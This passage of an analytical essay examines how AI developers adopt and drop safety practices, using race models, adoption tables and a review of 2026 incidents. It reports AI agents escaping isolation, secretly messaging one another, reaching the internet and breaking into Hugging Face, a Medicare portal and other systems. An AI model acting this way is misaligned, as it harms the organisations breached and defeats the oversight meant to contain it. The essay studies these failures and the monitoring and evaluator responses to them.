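In Boyd and Richerson's model of imitation, groups improve by combining good practices from different neighbours. AI companies have largely not done this, even though they can read all twelve frameworks for free, so lack of information can't be the reason. More likely, the companies didn't want to limit their managers' discretion, lacked the staff to carry out the commitments, or didn't think the commitments were useful. More time to observe each other wouldn't necessarily solve any of these problems.

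The *AI Safety Index* uses a broader range of evidence. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, gathered public documents and survey responses up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, four of which concern safety frameworks. The scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Published framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade and score |
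|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | No | D- | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | No | F | F (0.33) |

The four highest-ranked companies all have frameworks. xAI has one too, but it scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, which don't. The reviewers found nothing in xAI's procedures that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes its framework similar to Meyer and Rowan's ethics committee. The difference in scores is small, however, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to Chinese regulation. Companies that disclose little may also score worse than their conduct deserves.

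Developers can also partly undo safety practices they have adopted. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

A more recent practice spread much faster, at least as a promise. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same that day. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and others had signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which welcomed the two pledges, along with statements by the heads of several other AI companies.

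At the end of the month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, xAI's parent company. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, set up internal teams to check that the controls work, and bring in independent outsiders.

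| Date | Step | Days since 12 September |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI pledge to embed evaluators | 0 |
| 18 September | Anthropic names Accenture as its first embedded evaluator | 6 |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the accord | 17 |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR | 33 |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces agreements with four assessors | 65 |
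| 31 December | Accord signatories' target for hiring an external auditor | 110 |

Even the last of these dates is less than four months after the pledge, and METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. Companies can therefore respond within a single doubling, at least when they are building on work already under way, as Anthropic and OpenAI were. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions that METR had reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year, and OpenAI had also worked with outside evaluators for years.

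Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an embedded evaluator did not meet the conditions in the open letter, whose signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation work. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

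METR's arrangement is considerably stronger. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but it can't veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. No other evaluator had this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carried out narrower reviews and needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

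These terms seem to have emerged from bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two anonymous sources who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. If the anonymous sources are right, the promise spread before the companies had accepted one of its most important conditions.

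OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

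In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several outside researchers said this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

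Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He quotes a further restriction, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal, so readers will know something about what its reports leave out. This makes it harder for OpenAI to use the assessment purely for show.

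OpenAI adopted some of the practice's substance along with the label, since outsiders will examine unreleased models and training data. But it left out the most demanding part of the promise, which was to give outsiders access like an employee's.

On 3 December, the six companies that signed the accord met US administration officials to set dates for carrying out their commitments. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of December. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then. So although the companies adopted the accord in one afternoon, they still hadn't settled its minimum standards more than two months later.

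### Copying or a common cause?

Companies may adopt the same practice at about the same time because they copy each other or because something else affects them all. An extension of the logistic equation, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, includes both possibilities:

d*p*/d*t* = (*a* + *bp*)(1 − *p*)

As before, *p* is the share of adopters. The rate at which outside influences, such as laws or alarming news, lead companies to adopt is *a*, and *b* measures the influence of earlier adopters. The result is the ordinary logistic curve if *a* is zero. If *b* is zero, no company copies any other, but they may still all end up with the same practice.

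If companies copy each other, those without a practice should become more likely to adopt it as it spreads. The adoption of safety frameworks doesn't fit this pattern well. From September 2023 to the end of 2024, about 1.6 per cent of the companies without a framework adopted one each month. The monthly rate rose to about 19 per cent in the first three months of 2025, then fell to zero for the rest of the year, even though more companies than ever had frameworks that others could copy.

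The surge coincided with the Paris summit, so pressure from governments and from the companies' own public promises is the most likely explanation for most of the early 2025 frameworks. Imitation could still have played a part. If the remaining eight companies were the most reluctant, adoption would have stalled even if the others had been copying each other. Twelve adoptions are too few to separate these explanations with confidence.

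Governments may also have copied the early adopters. In Seoul, they asked companies for frameworks like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already produced. A company that published one only because governments expected it was still indirectly adopting an idea that METR had proposed and Anthropic had tried first. Early adopters can therefore influence an industry by giving governments an example, even if no competitor follows them voluntarily.

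Professional norms and imitation are the most plausible routes by which the practice reached OpenAI and Google DeepMind, since both published frameworks before the Seoul commitments. Their frameworks share Anthropic's basic structure of thresholds and matching safeguards but use different names and levels. The two companies may have adapted Anthropic's document, or all three may have drawn on METR's idea. Shared distinctive details would be better evidence of copying than the shared basic structure.

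There is some evidence that professional associations help safety practices spread. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they kept those commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance on such commitments, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the rest. But the six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are mostly large and wealthy, and they were among the first seven companies to make the commitments, so they had more time to keep them.

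Legal pressure best explains some of the later revisions. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers about five to eight companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December 2025 Anthropic became the first major company to describe how it would comply. The law can explain this new document, but not Anthropic's original framework, which it published more than two years earlier.

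Altman's pledge is the clearest case of imitation, because he made it in response to Anthropic's on the same day. Both companies had recently had to explain why their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. That might have led both to invite outside scrutiny anyway, but it wouldn't explain why they promised the same kind of employee-like access within hours of each other. Pressure seems to have mattered more when OpenAI came to carry out the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under the accord.

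The accord provides no evidence of copying among its signatories, since the government brought them together and they signed at the same time. Companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, would be a better test. If they hire similar auditors in 2027 without a law or a government request, imitation or professional norms would be the more likely reason.

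## Does competition between AI developers preserve or erode safety practices?

A safety practice keeps taking up a company's time and resources after it is adopted. If testing a model for dangerous abilities takes three weeks, it delays every release by three weeks and gives managers a reason each time to shorten the tests. Whether the practice survives depends on who rewards the company for keeping it and who gains from the delay.

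Customers favour safeguards that protect them. A bank doesn't want an AI agent that leaks account details, but it has little commercial reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon. Investors may fear lawsuits, but they also want growth. Staff can resign over a broken promise, which hurts a company most when few other people have their skills. Insurers can charge careless companies more, though they usually set prices from past losses and have no such record for a catastrophe. Regulators can make carelessness expensive. Fast rivals generally discourage safeguards, because they may release first while a developer's tests are still running.

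Bad publicity can strengthen several of these pressures at once. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) simulated self-interested developers and users, and found that media coverage can push developers towards safe products. Coverage fails to do this when it is unreliable, or when following it or making products safe costs too much. Unreliable coverage is a worry for frontier AI because outsiders can't see most of what a developer does before release.

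### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure from rivals in isolation. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Luck determines each team's capability, between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1 a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

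Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

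*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. More rivals and more enmity reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skipping precautions then makes up for less of the difference in capability.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to *μ* = 2 and shows the chance that the race ends in disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
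|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race is more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities, because the leader can then be only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, since more caution would give the runner-up a reason to cut its own precautions and overtake. AI companies publish benchmark scores with most of their releases, so they probably have a fair idea of who is ahead. The result concerns only knowledge of capabilities, so it gives no reason to hide safeguards, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

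Nothing evolves in this model, because the teams work out their best choice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the same choice by each cutting safety a little, then a little more in response to the others. That could take months, and no company would have to fail for it to happen.

### When careful teams survive

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between teams over many rounds, with a small payment in each round and a large prize at the end. Safe teams pay for precautions and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams pay nothing and move at a higher speed *s* (which earlier stood for the level of safety), but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their winnings. Teams tend to copy others that are doing better, as in the Cultural Evolution Society's model of two groups.

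When the prize is large and close, the small payments hardly matter. Two safe teams then share the prize and get ½ each, measured as a share of the prize for every round a safe team would need. An unsafe team racing a safe one gets (1 − *p*)*s*, and the safe team gets nothing. Two unsafe teams get half of (1 − *p*)*s* each. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the payoffs are:

| Chance of a setback | Each of two safe teams | Unsafe team against a safe one | Each of two unsafe teams |
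|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

At 20 per cent, the teams do best if they all ignore the precautions. At 90 per cent, ignoring them seldom helps a team, and careful teams win out. The problem arises in the middle row, where two safe teams get 0.50 each and two unsafe teams get only 0.30 each, but a team that abandons its precautions while its rival keeps them gets 0.60.

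The teams are better off all being safe than all being unsafe when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 per cent in this example. But imitation favours safe conduct only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent, because safe conduct spreads only if a safe team outperforms an unsafe one when half the opponents are of each kind. Between 33 and 78 per cent, imitation leads every team to unsafe conduct, although all of them would be better off safe. Adding more teams widens this range until imitation no longer favours safe conduct at any level of risk, since one unsafe team is enough to take the prize.

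When the prize is far off, what teams earn in each round matters more, and careful teams usually prevail. Expectations about when powerful AI will arrive can therefore determine which practices spread. Han and colleagues note that talk about how close the prize is might affect the race. A company that believes it has one year left has more to gain from cutting corners than one that expects to compete for thirty. A short deadline would then both leave less time for good practices to spread and strengthen selection against them.

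The model leaves out most of the people who might be harmed. In its main version, the setback hits only the unsafe team, and sharing it among the racers doesn't change the two thresholds. The public, which has no share in the prize, might well want precautions even when the chance of a setback is far below 33 per cent. On the other hand, the winner may not take everything. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that open and proprietary AI models could coexist in different markets, a possibility that existing race models mostly ignore. A company that can make a good profit in second place has less reason to take risks to come first.

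One remedy is to punish unsafe teams, but punishing all of them also slows down those whose haste does little harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) considers sanctions that apply only to teams that promised to be safe. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises this work, these sanctions greatly reduce unsafe conduct in the middle range without discouraging useful innovation elsewhere. California similarly fines companies that violate their own frameworks. But such sanctions don't work against a company that has withdrawn its promise or never made one.

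*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

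Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In unplanned analyses, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and also when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's move was fairly robust, but the effect of being behind depended on which other factors the analysis included. Every pair was in a race, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have been more careful without one.

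### Regulators who adapt

These race models treat the rules as fixed, but regulators respond to incentives too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who decide whether to trust an AI system, developers who decide whether to make it safe, and regulators who decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group copy more successful members of the same group. The regulators could be government agencies or private auditors.

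In the basic version of Alalawi and colleagues' model, enforcement costs regulators money and brings them nothing, so they stop enforcing the rules however heavy the fines are. The researchers then add a reward for regulators who catch unsafe developers. In one of their simulations, safety costs a developer 0.5 and the fine is 1.5. If all users trust the product, developers do better by being safe when more than a third of regulators enforce the rules. Enforcement also costs 0.5 and catching an offender brings a net reward of 1.5, so regulators do better by enforcing when more than a third of developers are unsafe.

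Regulators and developers can get stuck in an endless cycle. When many developers are unsafe, enforcement is worthwhile, and it makes developers behave. Regulators then stop enforcing because there are too few offenders to catch, and unsafe development returns. This cycle is tolerable if each lapse does limited damage, but not if a single lapse can cause a catastrophe, because enforcement would resume too late to prevent it.

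Users can break the cycle by refusing AI products unless the regulator has a good reputation. Regulators in the model receive funding only when people use AI, so they then benefit from enforcing the rules even if no developer is breaking them. This works when enforcement costs 0.5 and the funding is 4, but not when enforcement costs 5. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for frontier models, because evaluators need scarce experts and computing power. They recommend that governments pay for some of this capacity. User pressure also seems unlikely to work against every danger, since the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the product.

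A later model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), keeps the regulators fixed and lets users adjust their trust over repeated dealings with a developer. Strong punishment makes safe development worthwhile in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist or even dominate. Governments may also compete. Alalawi and colleagues suggest studying this as cultural group selection, in which developers move to places with rules they prefer and regulators copy the more successful jurisdictions. That could spread either better inspections or looser ones, depending on what counts as success.

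### Promises that depend on rivals

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing both development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next capability level.

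Anthropic dropped the promise after 29 months, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will adopt regardless of its rivals from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone.

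This is close to the middle row of the payoff table, except that Anthropic removed the promise before selection could. The company expected the promise to become a serious disadvantage. Anthropic adds that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", and no careless rival had overtaken it during a pause.

Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) says it found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Better evidence took so long to gather that more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The company also blames slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. It cites a RAND report which concludes that protecting a model from the most capable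 state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

A company has an interest in saying that its rivals forced it to retreat, so these explanations call for some caution. They are consistent with what the company's executives said elsewhere. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

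Anthropic kept the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had introduced in May 2025, which it says it could put in place alone without an unreasonable burden. It also promised to publish safety goals, which it describes as non-binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It therefore kept the practices that imposed a modest burden and dropped the one that might have required it to stop for as long as its rivals kept going. This fits the race models, in which a safeguard's survival depends on how much it slows the developer down.

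Anthropic also says it will try to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Han and colleagues included a similar strategy, which starts by being safe and then copies the opponent's last move. If every company instead waits for the others to go first, none will start. Even willing companies would need some way to check on each other.

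In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

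The last condition matters because if two companies each promised to remain more protective than the other, neither could use the clause to start a cycle of falling standards. But if a third company made no such promise, the other two could lower their standards each time it did, as long as they stayed just above it. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little risk, and so may a third. Each company can therefore honestly meet the condition while the industry's safeguards get steadily worse.

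### Releases that companies held back

Companies also sometimes give up speed for safety. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (September 2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Earlier in September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had also paused some training after its agents attacked other organisations' systems.

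These companies' delays show that competition has not yet eliminated caution, but neither case is a very demanding test. An agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so customers, lawyers and safety staff would all have wanted the delay. OpenAI had also begun rolling out the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before, so it had less to lose by waiting. A delay would be stronger evidence if the danger fell mainly on people who were not customers and the company had nothing else to sell.

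It would also help to know about models that companies released despite their own staff's doubts. Companies have good reasons to publicize their caution but not their compromises, so public examples probably overstate how often they put safety first.

### A population of six

Evolutionary forecasts of a race to the bottom assume that selection reliably favours whatever gives a company an advantage. That is reasonable for a large population, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Six firms signed the White House accord, for example.

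The Moran process, a standard model in population genetics, shows why the number matters. At each step, one firm chosen at random disappears and a copy of another takes its place. A firm with the practice in question is *r* times as likely to be the one copied as a firm without it. If one firm out of *N* has the practice at first, the chance that all of them eventually have it is

(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

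For a practice that doesn't affect how likely a firm is to be copied, this becomes 1/*N*. The table gives the chance that a practice takes over completely if it makes a firm 10 per cent less likely to be copied (*r* = 0.9), makes no difference, or makes a firm 10 per cent more likely to be copied (*r* = 1.1).

| Effect of the practice | 1 firm of 6 | 3 firms of 6 | 1 firm of 100 | 50 firms of 100 |
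|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% disadvantage | 12.6% | 42% | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| None | 16.7% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 10% advantage | 20.9% | 57% | 9.1% | 99% |

If one firm in a hundred adopts a safeguard that puts it at a competitive disadvantage, the safeguard has about three chances in a million of spreading to all of them. If there are only six firms, it has about one chance in eight, not much lower than if there were no disadvantage. When half the firms already have the safeguard, it will almost certainly disappear from a group of a hundred, but it has a 42 per cent chance of spreading to everyone in a group of six. Chance can also eliminate a safeguard that helps the firm using it. If only one of six firms has such a safeguard, it will still disappear about four times out of five.

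In a small industry, practices also spread or disappear because the companies using them succeed or fail for unrelated reasons. If the most careful developer happens to sign the best contract for computer chips, its safety tests may become common even though they contributed nothing to its growth. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends Price's equation to organisations that employ both people and AI agents, but this kind of luck makes such frameworks hard to apply. With six companies, a single lucky contract could reverse the sign of the equation's covariance between groups.

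Replacement of firms is also slow. Suppose one of six firms has a practice that neither helps nor hurts it competitively. If the practice eventually spreads to all six, this takes 30 replacements on average, or a century if each firm lasts twenty years. The timescale-mismatch objection is therefore right that nobody can rely on the failure of careless AI developers to spread good practices in time. But few frontier developers have failed so far, so their failures can't explain much of what has happened to safety practices. Managers made most of the changes themselves, often after seeing what other companies were doing. They can do this quickly. For example, Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy in the three months after version 3.0.

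Having only a few teams does little to protect a safety practice that puts those who follow it at a large disadvantage. In one case that Han and colleagues examine, unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60 per cent chance of a setback. Their imitation formula, applied to six teams instead of their usual hundred, gives a single unsafe team about an 86 per cent chance of converting the other five, and a single safe team about one chance in a million. One reason bad practices might spread faster than good ones is that a team gains from cutting corners even if no other team does, but gains from being careful only if the others are careful too.

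Whether the industry is closer to the Moran example or to this one depends on how much safety practices set a company back against its competitors, which nobody has measured well. A few weeks of testing might make little difference to a company's chances, while an indefinite pause could ruin them. There is therefore good reason to expect competition to erode the safeguards that set companies back the most, but not to expect it to erode all of them.

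These decisions are also easier to reverse than the outcome of selection. Once every firm that followed a practice has disappeared, someone has to reinvent it. Anthropic still has the staff who wrote its promise to pause, and it gave up that promise because of what it expected its rivals to do. If it could verify that they would pause too, it could restore the promise the next time it revised its policy.

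## How quickly can companies and governments learn from AI incidents?

An organisation can change its rules without having to fail first, so institutional learning could shorten a round of cultural selection to the time managers need to notice a problem, understand it and write a better rule. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems, and enough dates have been published to measure how long the companies and governments involved took to respond.

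### Correcting an error and changing a rule

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's *Organizational Learning* (1978) distinguishes two ways an organisation can react to an error. In single-loop learning it corrects the error but keeps the rule that led to it, while in double-loop learning it revises the rule. A nurse who replaces the wrong drug on a trolley has corrected an error. If the hospital then stops keeping similarly named drugs on the same shelf, it has changed a rule. One person can usually correct an error on the spot, but people have to agree about what went wrong before they can change a rule.

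OpenAI changed its rules in the summer of 2026, but too late to prevent a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have been isolated began leaving each other messages and reaching the internet during training. An internal team noticed this in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test they were running didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials, closed one weakness and finished rebuilding the affected service on 8 July. By the end of that day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

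The security team had fixed the faults it knew about, but its leaders hadn't realised that the agents were working together. After the break-in, OpenAI began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. It also clarified who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

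OpenAI already used this monitoring on much of its other work. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. One team had seen the warning signs, but nobody connected them in time with the safeguard that other teams had.

James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) helps explain how this can happen. Exploitation means getting better at what an organisation already does, and exploration means trying things whose value is uncertain. Both use the same staff and money, and organisations tend to favour exploitation because its benefits are quicker and more certain. A security team that closes a known weakness can show a result the same day, but if it spends the week looking for a kind of failure nobody has imagined, it may find nothing.

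March also built a model of how organisations learn from their own staff. The organisation has a "code", which is the set of beliefs it treats as official. Employees gradually adopt the code, while the code gradually adopts the views of employees who are right more often than it is. Suppose that among these better-informed employees, those who disagree with the code on some question outnumber those who agree by *k*. The chance that the code changes in one round is

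1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

where *p* measures how readily the organisation learns from its staff. If *p* is 0.1, a majority of one gives a 10 per cent chance of change and a majority of five gives 41 per cent. Meanwhile, the dissenters are under pressure to accept the official view. March found that organisations ended up knowing more when newcomers were slow to adopt the code, because the code had time to learn from them first. When he let the facts change over time, organisations with no staff turnover became steadily more mistaken, since everyone came to share the same outdated beliefs.

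This is a serious risk for an AI company, whose models change every few months. Staff who quickly learn to trust the usual procedures will handle familiar problems well but may dismiss the first sign of an unfamiliar one. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If that is true, the company was making *p* smaller. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI company has identified.

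### How long the companies took

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its agents' activity, and it began stopping the relevant tests that day. It linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

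OpenAI announced a wider pause in training on 18 August. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July, so the company may have acted well before the announcement. OpenAI published its technical report and new rules on 26 August.

News of another incident took much longer to reach the organisation it affected. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, and on 10 September it emailed the agency that operates Medicare. The email went to an inbox for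 tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI now notifies those affected immediately, even with partial information. Kwon announced this change of rule less than four weeks after the email.

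Anthropic was no quicker to discover its own incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI had made its disclosure nine days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a fourth case in September.

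The table below converts these delays into doublings of METR's time horizon, using both the recent doubling time of about four months and the older one of seven months.

| Interval in 2026 | Days | Doublings, at four months each | Doublings, at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI identifying its agents (11 to 20 July) | 9 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| Identification to announcement of a training pause (20 July to 18 August) | 29 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
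| Identification to report and new rules (20 July to 26 August) | 37 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email (19 June to 10 September) | 83 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic's earliest disclosed breach to its disclosure (April to 30 July) | 91 to 120 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

Once OpenAI's leaders understood what had happened, they changed the rules in 37 days. If the observation in late May had led to an equally quick response, the new rules would have been in place by about 2 July, more than a week before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because people probably respond faster to an attack on another company than to odd behaviour in a training run. But it suggests that most of the avoidable delay came before anyone started writing rules.

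These figures also leave out the slowest cases, which are the incidents nobody has found yet. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in late September. Many may turn out to be harmless. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's review costs more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 dedicated processors to go through its records. The review goes back to November 2025, so any breach it finds from the earliest months will have gone unnoticed for much longer than the one at Medicare.

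### Did the problems come back?

On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its new rules, another of its research models got out of its restricted environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegations, which no court has tested. The state alleges that OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within minutes, but that the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened.

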